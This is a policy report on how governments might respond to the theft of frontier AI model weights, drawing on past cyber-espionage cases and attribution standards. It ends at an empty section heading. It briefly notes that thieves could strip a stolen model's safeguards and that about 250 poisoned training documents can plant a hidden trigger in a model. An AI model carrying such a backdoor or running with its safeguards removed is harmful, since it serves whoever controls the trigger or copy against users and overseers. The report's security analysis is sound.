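# How states could respond to the theft of a frontier AI model: retaliation, sabotage and escalation

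## What is frontier model theft, and what can a victim state do about it?

Frontier model theft is the unauthorised copying of one of the most capable AI models of its time. The thief may be a foreign state, a company or a criminal group. The immediate victim is the company that trained the model, but its government also has a stake, because these models have military and intelligence uses and a theft can give a rival a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to make. A government that discovers a theft can respond in many ways, from keeping quiet to attacking the data centres where the thief runs its copy.

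### Weights, and what a thief needs besides

A frontier AI model consists mostly of weights, numbers that the developer adjusts during training until the model gives useful outputs. The developer then stores them in what *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for regulating frontier AI, describes as in effect a single computer file. A trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fill about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a RAND study quoted in *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), explains that the weights deserve special protection because they combine the results of everything expensive in training: the computing power, the processed data and the improvements in algorithms. In some cases, whoever acquires the weights can use the full model at a tiny fraction of what it cost to train.

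Security specialists call the copying of data out of a network without permission exfiltration. When a model is stolen this way, the developer and its customers can still use the original, so nobody notices a missing file. The developer loses its exclusive possession of the model. Unlike the return of a stolen painting or stock of uranium, the seizure of one copy does not undo this loss, because the thief can make others for almost nothing.

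To run stolen weights, however, a thief needs compute, the chips and data centres used to train and operate models. How much it needs depends on what it wants the model for. Banerjee points out in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that a state such as Russia could not make money by selling public access to a stolen model, because it lacks the chips and the economies of scale to match OpenAI's prices. A hacking unit that wants the model for its own operations could manage with far less compute, because it has far fewer users to serve.

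The thief also needs software that loads the weights, spreads the work over many chips and connects the model to tools such as a web browser. Some of that software is free to download, but the developer may have written some of it for its own model, and the thief must then steal that part too or write a replacement.

A thief who copies a model still lacks the engineers who made it. Andrew Lohn, who leads a team working on AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told a US congressional commission that an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, which prints the finest circuits on chips, is hard to build even from stolen designs, and that keeping it running takes decades of experience (Lohn 2026, *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*). Running a stolen model is probably much easier, since many companies already run large models that others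 trained. The thief would miss the original engineers more when trying to improve the model or train its successor. Lohn adds that the protection staff expertise provides is weakening, because as companies hand work to AI agents, they write down more of what their staff know in a form that an intruder can copy.

### Four acts that go by the name of theft

Officials and journalists use "theft" for at least four different acts, and a response that suits one may be useless against another.

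Copying the weights is the most serious form of model theft because it gives the thief the whole model permanently. A company that hosts its own model can refuse dangerous requests and close accounts, but it loses that control over a stolen copy. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that someone with the weights could remove the safeguards and distribute the unrestricted model widely. A victim state may therefore care about a theft even when the thief is not a strategic rival.

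Taking algorithms or code is a different loss. In May 2026 a hacking group called TeamPCP offered to sell about 450 code repositories from Mistral, a French AI developer. TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online* reported that the repositories held about five gigabytes of code for training, fine-tuning, benchmarking and delivering models, and that the asking price was about $25,000. Mistral confirmed that attackers had contaminated its software development kit, the package that customers use to connect to its models, but said that its core systems and user data were unaffected. Its advisory, *TanStack supply chain attack affecting Mistral SDK packages*, traced the contamination to an automated worm and an affected developer device. Accounts of what was taken differ, as the OECD's *Mistral AI Source Code Stolen in Major Data Breach* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident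 database, also includes training data.

Code of this sort can help a rival train a model, but the rival still has to pay for the training, which may be one reason the price was so low. Stolen code is also hard to take back. Four months later, code was on sale again. Mistral denied a new breach, and Amir (2026), in *Mistral denies a fresh security breach*, reported that the code looked much like the material from May.

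Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, which copies some of its abilities without touching its weights. The distiller doesn't have to break into anything, because it can send the model many questions and keep the answers. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that the three US agencies said in September 2026 that six China-based firms had done this on a large scale to the main American models, Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. It is unsettled whether distillation is legally theft. Lohn told the commission in April that he could not say for certain whether US statutes on computer fraud, copyright or economic espionage forbid it. Even so, the US measures against distillation in 2026 are the closest any government has so far come to responding to the theft of a model.

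Unauthorised use of a hosted model leaves the intruder with no copy. In LLMjacking, an intruder steals a customer's credentials and runs the model on the provider's machines at the customer's expense. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that Google's investigators saw fraudulent charges above $100,000 in a single day, and totals of up to $1 million at some organisations before anyone cut off the access. The unauthorised use in 2026 of Claude Mythos, a model that the US developer Anthropic had kept from general release, was of this kind. The victim can stop all further use by revoking the credentials.

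### Why a state would steal a model

Lohn's testimony of 30 April 2026 gives reasons why China might or might not steal AI models. Until recently, he said, China had only limited motives to do so, but that was changing because the best models had begun to give a tactical advantage, above all in hacking. In 2025 the company XBow topped a leaderboard for finding software flaws, ahead of every human on it. Mythos then alarmed cybersecurity specialists, and Lohn argued that China, which could not try the model, would have to steal it to learn what it could do. AI companies also hold lists of thousands of newly found flaws in other people's software. An intelligence service would want those lists whether or not it wanted the model.

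He also named a commercial motive. Stolen weights, algorithms or know-how could strengthen China's own industry and weaken American companies' markets and influence.

Yet Lohn thinks China is competing to have its models widely used, by making them free, cheap to develop and good enough for many purposes, whereas American companies want the most capable model at any price. China blocks American AI services. When the US loosened its export controls on chips, China did not buy the chips on offer, at least up to the week before Lohn spoke. Its leaders may fear depending on technology that a foreign government could cut off in a crisis. They also have reason to distrust a foreign model's contents, because researchers have shown that as few as 250 documents in the training data can plant a hidden trigger. All the same, Chinese companies have smuggled in billions of dollars' worth of restricted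 chips, and Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic all accuse China of training copies on their models' outputs, a practice known as distillation. Lohn calls the incentives mixed, which seems right. They favour distillation for commercial products but make stealing weights more attractive for narrower uses such as hacking.

*AI Security Priorities* says a theft could erase years of technological advantage. Lohn puts Chinese models about half a year behind the leading American ones, which suggests a gain of months from stealing a model already on sale. A gain of years is more plausible if the thief takes an unreleased model or uses its copy to speed up its own research. A state with little or no AI industry would make a bigger jump, but it would also have the least compute and the fewest engineers to make use of the model.

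### The record so far

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, found no confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. The closest thing to one since then is a breach at Fireworks AI, an American company that runs openly available models for other businesses. On 9 November 2026, Fireworks told customers that intruders had accessed secrets (in effect, passwords and access keys), datasets and "incomplete model weights" for a limited set of accounts, according to *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026). *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (Claims Journal, 2026) gives the wording as "incomplete models". Neither article names a frontier model. The company linked the intrusion to financially motivated criminals and did not mention a state.

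The Fireworks breach does not overturn Bengio and colleagues' finding about frontier models, and by early December 2026 nobody had publicly confirmed the theft of one. The breach does show how slowly the facts can come out. Fireworks noticed the misuse of its credentials on 6 October, at first said it had no evidence that anyone had reached customers' models, and took a month to correct that statement. A government that chose its response in the first week would have relied on a mistaken account of what had happened.

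The absence of publicly reported thefts also does not show that none has happened. A thief has no reason to announce a success, a company may not detect the copying, and a company or government that does detect it may prefer to say nothing. There is some reason to expect thefts, too. *Certified Safe* cites the RAND study for the view that even heavy spending on security might not keep out the most capable states. That judgment dates from 2024, and defences and attackers have both changed since.

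### The possible replies and what each can achieve

A victim state can stay silent, protest in private, blame the thief in public, indict the people involved, impose sanctions, mount a cyber operation against the stolen copy, or sabotage or bomb the compute that runs it. These options run roughly from least to most severe, though broad sanctions on a country's chip supply may hurt it more than a small cyber operation that deletes some files.

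A victim state can respond to undo the thief's gain, to punish the thief, and to deter the next theft. A measure that serves one of these aims well may do nothing for another.

| Reply | Undoes the gain? | Punishes? | Deters the next theft? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | No, though the victim can keep watching the thief | No | No |
| Private protest | No | Hardly | Perhaps, if it carries a believable warning |
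| Public blame | No | Some embarrassment | A little, by showing that the victim can identify thieves |
| Indictment | No | Limits travel for the accused; prison only after an arrest | Individuals perhaps, governments less |
| Sanctions | Partly, if they keep chips from the thief | Yes, in money and trade | Possibly |
| Cyber operation on the copy | Yes, if it reaches every copy | Little | Only if the thief learns who did it |
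| Sabotage or strikes on compute | Partly; the thief may run the copy elsewhere | Severely | Possibly, at the risk of war |

An indictment is the clearest example of a response that punishes the theft without undoing the gain. It can confine an intelligence officer to his own country for life while his employer goes on using the model. Secretly deleting the stolen copy would undo the gain completely if it worked, but the thief might mistake the deletion for a technical fault, and other governments would not be deterred because they would not hear about it.

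The effect of restricting the thief's access to compute depends largely on how the thief is using the model. Sanctions on chips or damage to data centres could stop a company from offering a stolen model to millions of customers. They would do much less against the hacking unit, which is probably the user the victim fears most, because it might need only a small cluster of chips in an ordinary building. Even if the copy survives, a measure that keeps the thief from using it for half a year would remove much of its value, because frontier models become outdated quickly.

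A victim state's options also depend on what was taken and how. Distillation leaves no stolen file to delete, and no operation can erase what a rival's engineers have learned from reading stolen code.

Any state with a capable AI developer could be a victim of model theft. Most writing on the subject has the United States as the victim and China as the thief, but the Mistral case shows that others can lose valuable material too. Victims would not all have the same ways to respond. The United States can restrict a thief's access to American chips, while France has no comparable leverage alone and would need its European Union partners or the United States to make sanctions effective. China would have less to lose from the theft of models its companies already publish for download, but as much to lose as any other state from the theft of a model they had kept private.

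## How have states responded to earlier thefts of secrets?

Nobody has publicly confirmed the theft of a frontier model, so the best guide to how a government would respond is how governments responded to other thefts. Some famous cases are old, such as the Soviet theft of American atomic secrets in the 1940s and the Farewell dossier, a file on Soviet technology theft that France shared with the United States in 1981. The network intrusions of the past fifteen years are more like the copying of model weights, because the thief copies files and leaves the originals in place. The United States was the main victim in most of the well-documented intrusions, so they are better evidence of how it responds than of how states respond in general.

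### The 2014 indictment and the 2015 agreement

In May 2014 a US grand jury charged five officers of the Chinese military's Unit 61398 with hacking five American companies and a trade union. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Five Chinese Military Hackers for Cyber Espionage Against U.S. Corporations*, these were the first criminal charges against known state actors for hacking. In 2010 one officer allegedly stole design specifications for a nuclear plant's pipes from Westinghouse, which was then building four plants in China and negotiating with a Chinese state-owned company. In 2012 another officer and an accomplice allegedly copied thousands of files from the solar manufacturer SolarWorld, including its costs and its lawyers' advice in a trade dispute. A third had done programming for a state-owned company, including a secret database of intelligence about the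 iron and steel industries. These links let prosecutors argue that the officers had stolen to benefit particular businesses, which the United States regards as different from ordinary spying.

The United States charged the five officers two to six years after the thefts, and fifteen months after the security company Mandiant publicly traced years of corporate hacking to their unit. Tandon (2014) reported in *US files first charges on hacking, infuriating China* that China summoned the US ambassador and suspended cooperation on cyber issues. None of the five officers has stood trial.

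The United States then added the threat of sanctions. In April 2015 President Obama signed an order allowing sanctions on people and companies involved in serious hacking, including the theft of trade secrets. By September newspapers were reporting that his officials were preparing to use it against Chinese companies. On 16 September, shortly before President Xi Jinping was due in Washington, Obama called the alleged thefts "an act of aggression that has to stop", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*.

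On 25 September the two presidents reached an agreement. Its central promise, according to the White House's *President Xi Jinping's State Visit to the United States* (2015), was that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" to give companies a competitive advantage. The two sides also set up a hotline and agreed to hold talks twice a year. The agreement was not legally binding, and it left each government free to steal the other's military and diplomatic secrets.

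The 2015 agreement between the United States and China on commercial hacking remains the clearest case of a victim getting the accused state to promise to stop. Obama got the promise by threatening sanctions that he did not impose. The United States had still not sanctioned China over commercial hacking at the end of 2018, according to *The Failure of the United States' Chinese-Hacking Indictment Strategy* (Goldsmith and Williams, 2018).

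### Why the intrusions fell

FireEye, an American security company that had by then bought Mandiant, tried to measure what happened next. Its report *Redline Drawn* (2016) covers nearly three and a half years of activity by 72 groups that FireEye believed worked from China or for Chinese interests. FireEye found 262 successful break-ins, 182 of them in the United States. Intrusions fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016, according to FireEye figures cited in FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). Fortune's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported that American security executives and government advisers had told Reuters that China appeared to be keeping its word.

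FireEye dated the start of the decline to mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement, which fits poorly with that reading. It also saw a further dip just before Xi's visit, which it thought China might have arranged to avoid embarrassment. The timing fits the indictment, which came out in mid-2014, better than it fits the agreement. It also fits Xi's reorganisation of the military and his campaign against officials who used state resources for private ends. FireEye credited a mixture of these reforms, public exposure and American pressure, and did not estimate how much each had contributed.

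Goldsmith and Williams, two legal scholars, were much less impressed. They argued that Chinese hackers had probably become better at hiding, and that Xi had cracked down on military hackers who were freelancing. FireEye's data cannot rule out better hiding, because the company could count only the intrusions it detected, mostly among its own customers. Better hiding is also plausible because China moved commercial hacking from the military to a civilian agency after the indictment, according to a November 2015 *Washington Post* report cited in *Attribution by Indictment*. If the new teams were more careful, FireEye would have counted fewer intrusions even if China was stealing as much as before.

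The second explanation is compatible with American influence. Goldsmith himself argued in 2016 that American attribution helped Xi's centralisation and anti-corruption efforts, presumably because it showed him what his officers were doing. The indictment could then have worked by serving Xi's domestic interests, without making China's leaders fear the United States.

The decline did not last, whatever its cause. Several of the thefts that US prosecutors charged in 2017 and 2018 took place after the 2015 promise, and Goldsmith and Williams wrote that by late 2018 the US government was reporting that commercial theft had fully resumed. At most, the evidence supports a two- or three-year drop in the kind of hacking that American companies could see.

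### The personnel records

In June 2015, while this pressure on China was building, the US government disclosed that hackers had broken into its Office of Personnel Management (OPM). They took data on more than 22 million people, including applications for security clearances, with health and financial histories, fingerprints and the names of relatives and friends. A foreign intelligence service could use this data to identify people with access to American secrets and work out how to approach them.

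Officials had little doubt that China was responsible, but the administration chose not to accuse it. One reason, according to SBS's *US avoids blaming China in data theft seen as fair game*, a *Washington Post* article from July 2015, was that a public case might have exposed how American agencies had traced the theft, probably in part by intercepting foreign officials' communications. Officials also considered the theft to be within the traditional bounds of espionage. Michael Hayden, a former head of the National Security Agency (NSA), said he would have done the same "in a heartbeat". James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, called China the leading suspect and expressed admiration for the operation in the same talk, according to C4ISRNET's *OPM attack raises delicate political questions* (2015).

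The other worry was that China would respond in kind. One US security official asked whether China would start indicting NSA staff if the United States indicted Chinese intelligence officers for this kind of spying.

Not everyone agreed with the restraint. Clingendael's *Deterring cyber-espionage requires a more intelligent US approach* cites a *New York Times* report that officials considered the theft so large that it required retaliation. One official described a compromise to the *Post* in which the government would impose sanctions without mentioning OPM, but privately tell China that the theft was part of the reason. Robert Knake, a former White House cyber official, objected to holding back. He said that spies risked arrest or expulsion during the Cold War, but a hacker working from China or Russia runs no personal risk, so doing nothing effectively permits far more spying than was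 ever possible before.

In practice the government responded defensively. It tightened security on federal networks and took counter-intelligence measures to protect employees whom China might try to recruit. The *Post*'s sources disclosed no government attempt to corrupt or destroy the stolen data. Chinese hackers continued to collect personal records from other targets, including the hotel company Marriott.

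### SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange

By 2021 the US government had become more willing to penalise spying on it. In December 2020 investigators found that intruders had tampered with an update to Orion, a network-management program made by SolarWinds. About 18,000 customers had installed the update, and the intruders used it to get into nine federal agencies and roughly a hundred companies. They read email and, at Microsoft, downloaded some source code.

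President Biden responded to the SolarWinds breach on 15 April 2021, four months after its discovery. He blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service, expelled ten diplomats, sanctioned six Russian technology companies and barred American financial institutions from buying newly issued Russian government debt. These measures also answered Russian interference in the 2020 election, so it is hard to say how severe the response to SolarWinds alone would have been. Russia expelled ten American diplomats in return.

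The White House objected to the scale of the operation and to the cost for the companies that had to clean up their networks. It did not claim that spying on governments was off limits. The hackers continued their attacks. In May 2021 Microsoft reported that the same group had sent malicious emails to about 3,000 accounts from a mailing service that the US foreign aid agency used, and in early 2024 it disclosed that the group had read the email of Microsoft's senior executives.

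Many more governments responded to the other major intrusion of that period, but their response was milder. In early 2021 hackers exploited flaws in Microsoft Exchange, software that many organisations use to run their own email. When Microsoft published a fix in March, other hackers rushed to attack servers that still lacked it, and there were tens of thousands of victims worldwide.

On 19 July 2021, four and a half months after the disclosure, the United States, Britain, the European Union, NATO, Japan and others issued coordinated statements. The United States tied the hackers to China's Ministry of State Security, its main civilian intelligence agency, while the EU said only that the activity had come from Chinese territory. Nobody imposed sanctions for the hack. Coordinating so many governments probably limited how much they could do, and several of them depended heavily on trade with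 China.

China rejected the accusation. In 2023 Chinese hackers used a stolen Microsoft key to read the email of senior US officials, including the commerce secretary. In July 2025 Italian police arrested a Chinese man whom the United States accused of taking part in the earlier Exchange hack.

### Salt Typhoon and the trade truce

A group of Chinese hackers, which security researchers named Salt Typhoon, broke into telephone and internet companies in the United States and many other countries. The hackers took call records from the American networks and reportedly reached the phones of Donald Trump and JD Vance during the 2024 election campaign.

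The first penalty came quickly for such a case. On 17 January 2025, less than four months after the press first reported the intrusions, the US Treasury sanctioned a Sichuan company that it accused of direct involvement. A month later, hackers compromised devices belonging to a Canadian telecommunications company, and Canada's cyber agency thought they were probably Salt Typhoon.

That penalty came in the last days of the Biden administration. The Trump administration prepared a larger one, against the Ministry of State Security itself, but then halted it, the *Financial Times* reported on 3 December 2025. Malay Mail's *Washington pauses punishing Chinese hackers on rare earths deal* (2025) attributes the halt to the trade truce of 30 October, in which the United States dropped a threatened 100 per cent tariff and China held off on requiring licences for exports of rare earths, minerals that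 many industries need. The Treasury declined to comment, so the account rests on the newspaper's sources. Axios' *How China is shackling Trump's cyber agenda* (2025) reports that a US official, when asked, did not dispute the account and spoke of keeping trade ties beneficial "without compromising" on security.

In August 2025, agencies from the United States and a dozen other countries publicly named three Chinese companies that had supported the Salt Typhoon hackers. Axios later wrote that the administration had made no public response to Salt Typhoon at all. That is too strong, given the August announcement, but it seems right that the administration had imposed no penalties.

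The pause had a precedent in December 2018, when the Trump administration considered sanctions to accompany an indictment of Chinese hackers. Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin reportedly blocked them for fear of derailing trade talks. Matt Pearl, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told Axios that past administrations had also commonly toned down their actions against China during economic negotiations.

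The administration has since used a milder measure against China. In August 2026 the Justice Department seized internet domains behind two hacking platforms, which it said a company in Nanjing ran for clients including the Ministry of State Security and the military. KSL's *US says Chinese hackers broke into Justice Department, NASA, Federal Reserve, Senate* also lists the Energy Department as a victim and says the group had been active since at least 2018. The seizure disrupted the operation after about eight years of use. *The Cyber Gap*, by Ferren, Segal and Doshi, concluded a month later that American offensive operations had disrupted individual Chinese campaigns without meaningfully reducing China's capacity, and that efforts to deter China had not changed its behaviour. It focuses on hidden access planted in infrastructure, as in the Volt Typhoon campaign, but its assessment also covers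 espionage.

### China as the accuser

China has also presented itself as a victim, and its responses have grown more like American ones. In June 2022 Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, which does aerospace and defence research, announced that foreign hackers had attacked it. In September China's national computer virus centre and the security company Qihoo 360 blamed the NSA, which they said had stolen more than 140 gigabytes of data from Chinese targets over several years. They also published a list of the tools it had allegedly used. The foreign ministry condemned the operation and demanded an explanation, but China announced no sanctions.

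In April 2025 police in Harbin went further and put three alleged NSA agents on a wanted list, accusing them of attacks on the Asian Winter Games and on infrastructure in the region. This was close to what the American official had feared ten years earlier when he argued against indictments over OPM. In October 2025 the Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of breaking into the National Time Service Center, which keeps China's official time, in an operation it said began in 2022.

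The United States has not confirmed these accusations, and outside experts cannot check most of the evidence. If they are true, the NSA already had access to the time centre's systems when China publicly blamed it for the university hack, and it continued the operation afterwards. China relied on publicity in its responses, and it is not clear that they achieved more than the American ones did.

### Government secrets, company secrets and AI models

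| Theft | Who held the secrets | Time from disclosure to public reply | Strongest public reply | What the accused did next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 61398 | Companies and a trade union | 15 months | Indictment, then a threat of sanctions | Visible hacking fell for two or three years |
| OPM | Government | No official accusation at the time | None | Kept collecting personal data |
| SolarWinds | Government and companies | 4 months | Sanctions and expulsions | New intrusions within weeks |
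| Microsoft Exchange | Mostly private organisations | 4½ months | Joint blame | New intrusions |
| Salt Typhoon | Telecommunications companies | Under 4 months | Sanctions on one company | New intrusions |
| Northwestern Polytechnical | A university with military research | 2½ months | Public blame | Unknown |

In 2014 and 2015 the United States responded differently to thefts of commercial and government secrets. It prosecuted the theft of pipe designs but made no official accusation over the OPM theft, which probably did more harm to national security. The *Post* noted that this sent an odd signal that Washington would go further to defend industry's secrets than to protect its own employees.

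Since 2021 the distinction has been much less useful for predicting responses. SolarWinds was mainly political espionage, yet it drew the heaviest penalties in the table. The trade relationship between the two countries seems to matter at least as much as the type of secret. Russia had little economic leverage over the United States in 2021, while China has a great deal, and American governments shelved sanctions on China in 2018 and 2025. Nobody can separate these influences with confidence, because there are so few cases and different presidents made the decisions.

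Commercial theft can still draw a penalty during a trade truce. On 19 October 2026 the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities linked to Ding Linwei, a former Google engineer whom a jury had convicted in January of stealing the company's AI secrets. The two governments had extended their truce less than a month earlier (Rao, *Washington and Beijing extend trade truce despite simmering tensions*, 2026). But the targets were a start-up that Ding had founded, an investment firm and three of its funds, which matter far less to Beijing than its intelligence ministry does. The law also requires the US government to impose sanctions for significant theft of trade secrets, according to *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (China Money Network, 2026). Beijing still said it strongly opposed the sanctions (ABC News, *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese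 firms tied to ex-Google engineer*, 2026).

The delays are a bigger problem for AI than for most earlier thefts. Stolen emails and personnel files keep their value for years, so a reply that takes four months is reasonably prompt. But if the leading American models are about half a year ahead of China's, as Lohn estimates, a thief could get most of the benefit of a stolen model in those four months.

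Stealing a privately owned model with military uses could count as either commercial or political espionage, depending on which test a government applies. Under the 2015 US-China agreement, the test is why the secret was stolen. The *Outcome list of President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States* (2015), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, uses much the same wording as the White House, and both versions cover only theft meant to give companies a commercial advantage. A Chinese agency would therefore break the agreement if it stole an American model and passed it to a Chinese developer, but not if it stole the model for its own hackers.

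The victim can rarely tell which of these has happened. FireEye concluded that nobody could firmly classify a theft of navigation technology, which has both military and commercial uses, without seeing how the thief used the data. The Cipher Brief's *Chinese Cyber Spies Target Asian Neighbors* makes a similar point about South Korean and Japanese conglomerates whose products have military applications. The theft of a general-purpose model would be even harder to classify, because an intelligence agency could use its copy for months and then pass it to companies.

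In practice, American prosecutors have paid more attention to who owned the secret. In August 2014 they charged Su Bin, a Chinese businessman, over the theft of military aircraft data from Boeing and Lockheed Martin, although the obvious user was China's air force. In 2020 they indicted four Chinese military officers for taking the personal data of about 145 million Americans from the credit agency Equifax. The data had much the same intelligence value as the OPM records, but a private company held it, and this time the government treated the theft as a crime.

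By that ownership test, the United States would almost certainly call the theft of an American developer's model commercial espionage, whatever the thief wanted it for. China could reply that its agency had taken a military capability and that this was ordinary espionage, which is what American officials called the OPM theft. The United States also has a reason not to apply the test too strictly, because a rule against stealing any company's model would also bind American agencies that wanted to learn what an unreleased Chinese model could do. In 2015 Obama said that his government did not spy for commercial gain, in remarks reproduced by the USC US-China Institute, but he did not promise to leave privately owned technology alone.

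## How sure must a state be of who did it?

A government has to decide who stole a model before it can argue over whether the theft was commercial or political. Security specialists call this attribution, a word they use for both the private judgement and the public accusation. A government may be ready to make the judgement long before it can make the accusation.

### Which machine, which group, which government

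Investigators have to identify the machine used to steal the files, the group that controlled it, and the government, if any, that the group worked for. The machine is usually the easiest to find and the least informative. Intruders rent servers or break into other people's, so the address in the victim's logs often belongs to a bystander.

Linking a group's attack to a government can take years. In 2012 a group calling itself the Izz ad-Din al-Qassam Cyber Fighters claimed responsibility for attacks on the websites of large American banks. *Act and Actor Attribution in Cyberspace* (2014) recounts that researchers disagreed about whether the group was responsible, and that Senator Joe Lieberman blamed Iran. Four years later, in 2016, US prosecutors charged seven Iranians, employees of two private companies that allegedly worked for Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Whether such companies' acts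 count as the state's own is a further legal question.

*Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014), the standard account of how investigators work, divides the job into three layers. On the technical layer, analysts study how the intruders got in and what they left behind. Intruders reuse servers and code because replacing them takes time and money, so a server used in two break-ins may link the two. Working hours can also help identify intruders. The Unit 61398 officers whom the United States charged in 2014 set their servers to be inactive at lunchtime, overnight and at weekends, and the active hours matched the business day in Shanghai.

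On the operational layer, analysts combine these traces with other intelligence and test competing explanations. They ask how much skill and preparation the theft took, and whether an insider helped. Rid and Buchanan consider an insider more likely when the intruder needed proprietary knowledge that is hard to get. That could well apply to the theft of a model, since the thief has to know where the developer keeps the weights and which software runs them. On the strategic layer, senior officials ask who would have wanted to steal the model and why, and they should check the analysts' conclusions for weak assumptions.

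Investigators tend to become less certain as they move from technical questions to political ones. Log files can show how an intruder got in, but they rarely show why. A wide range of sources, which intelligence agencies call a wide "aperture", helps most at that point. In 1998 American officials discovered that someone had been copying files from the Pentagon, NASA and several universities. Investigators started with the digital traces, then added intercepted communications, human informants and old overhead images of suspect buildings, which they checked for newly installed communications equipment. Those additional sources let them attribute the intrusions to the Russian government with reasonable certainty.

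After a model theft, the developer would have the logs and the government the intercepted communications, so neither could identify the thief well alone. A victim state without a large intelligence service would probably have to rely on an ally's.

Companies sometimes trace a hack to a government agency by themselves. In 2014 a researcher at the security company CrowdStrike traced a hacker's nickname to a man called Chen Ping, and then found his online photo album. Pictures in a folder named "office" showed military hats and the Shanghai headquarters of a Chinese army unit. Rid and Buchanan point out that the most convincing published evidence tends to come from mistakes like this, and that a more careful adversary takes longer to identify.

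### What "high confidence" means

American intelligence agencies grade their judgements as low, moderate or high confidence. A 2018 guide from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the agencies, explains how the grades apply to cyber attribution. Low confidence means more than half of the evidence points one way but significant gaps remain. Moderate confidence means the evidence is clear and convincing, with only circumstantial cases for the alternatives. High confidence means the evidence puts the judgement beyond a reasonable doubt and leaves no reasonable alternative.

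Intelligence agencies can differ in how confident they are of the same judgement. In January 2017 the CIA and the FBI had high confidence that Russia's leaders had tried to help Donald Trump win the 2016 election, while the NSA had only moderate confidence. High confidence can also be misplaced, as it was in October 2002 when American agencies judged that Iraq was continuing its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes.

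Investigators can misread evidence because they expect a particular culprit. Rid and Buchanan imagine Saudi investigators who find that a few local Shia activists attacked the national oil company, and who then assume without enough evidence that Iran gave the orders. American investigators of a stolen model would expect to find that China was responsible. That expectation is reasonable given China's record, but it makes ambiguous clues seem stronger than they are. For example, hacking during Shanghai office hours would seem to implicate China, even though Singapore, Taipei and Perth are in the same time zone.

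### How much proof each reply needs

The level of proof a state needs depends on how it responds. The table gives American rules for the domestic measures, with the European Union's for comparison. Countermeasures are normally unlawful acts that international law permits in response to another state's unlawful act.

| Reply | Standard of proof | Who checks it | Can the evidence stay secret? |
|---|---|---|---|
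| Criminal conviction | Beyond a reasonable doubt; probable cause is enough for an indictment | Judge and jury | Mostly not, because the defence must be able to answer it |
| Export listing | Reasonable cause to believe, based on specific facts | A committee of government departments | Largely |
| Sanctions | US: reason to believe. EU: a sufficiently solid factual basis | Courts, if the target sues; US judges defer more to the government | US: yes, judges can read it in private. EU: less easily |
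| Countermeasures | No agreed standard; a state that gets it wrong is liable for its own act | Usually nobody, or an international court years later | Yes, though other states may not believe the accusation |
| Use of force | No agreed standard; many lawyers ask for clear and convincing evidence | Other governments, the UN Security Council, perhaps an international court | In law perhaps; in practice allies will want to see it |

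Harsher replies do not always require more proof. A prosecutor needs more proof to imprison one hacker than the Commerce Department needs to put his employer on the Entity List, its list of foreign parties that need a licence to receive US-controlled goods. The law is vaguest about how much proof a state needs before it takes countermeasures or uses force, the replies where a mistake would do the most harm.

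International judges nevertheless demanded strong evidence when such a case reached them. The United States destroyed Iranian oil platforms in 1987 and 1988, after a missile hit a tanker and a mine hit an American warship. In 2003 the International Court of Justice called the evidence that Iran had laid the mine "highly suggestive, but not conclusive", and rejected the American claim of self-defence.

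A sensible government would decide how sure it must be by considering the consequences of being wrong. Moderate confidence might justify an export listing, which the government can later lift with an apology. Anything destructive should require high confidence based on more than one kind of source, because the government cannot undo the destruction of a data centre or restore the secrecy of its access to a rival's network once an operation has exposed it.

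### Certain in private, unable to prove it in public

A government may know who stole a model from a source it cannot reveal. The best evidence is often an intercepted call or hidden access to the thief's network, and the government loses the source once the thief learns of it. An ally who supplied the intelligence may also forbid its release. American officials had this problem in 2015 over the stolen personnel records.

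In December 2014, less than a month after hackers crippled Sony Pictures, the FBI blamed North Korea and pointed to similarities in code and infrastructure. Many independent specialists thought this evidence was weak. The *New York Times* reported in January 2015 that the NSA had broken into North Korean networks years earlier, which would explain why the government was so certain and why it refused to say how it knew.

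Rid and Buchanan argue that governments should still publish more detail than they are inclined to. Details make an accusation more credible, let outside specialists correct or extend the analysis, and help other potential victims block the same intruder. They compare the 2014 indictment of the Chinese officers, which listed victims, dates and stolen files, with a 2012 speech in which the US defence secretary, Leon Panetta, hinted, without giving evidence, that Iran had attacked the Saudi oil company. The indictment contained little forensic proof, but it did more for the government's credibility than the speech did.

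The case against publishing evidence is that intruders also read the reports, learn from their exposed mistakes, and may shut down their operations. When the security company Kaspersky published a report on a Spanish-language spying operation in 2014, the operators dismantled it within an hour. That outcome helps a victim who wants the spying to stop, but hurts a state that is secretly tracking a stolen model. Published evidence about a model theft could also show the next thief how the developer stores its weights.

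*Publicly Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Egloff and Smeets, 2023) concludes that governments have to weigh competing considerations case by case when deciding whether to attribute an attack publicly. Officials should consider how well they understand the operation and the group behind it, the geopolitical situation, the positions of allies and the law, and should not assume that more public attribution is always better. EU Cyber Direct's *Striking the Right Balance* recommends that states that do accuse another show "reasonable transparency" and explain some of their reasoning. After the theft of a model, a government could publish the technical traces and show intercepted communications only to a few allies. That would not persuade the accused state or its friends, but it might be enough to bring others into joint sanctions.

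### The forged clue at the Winter Olympics

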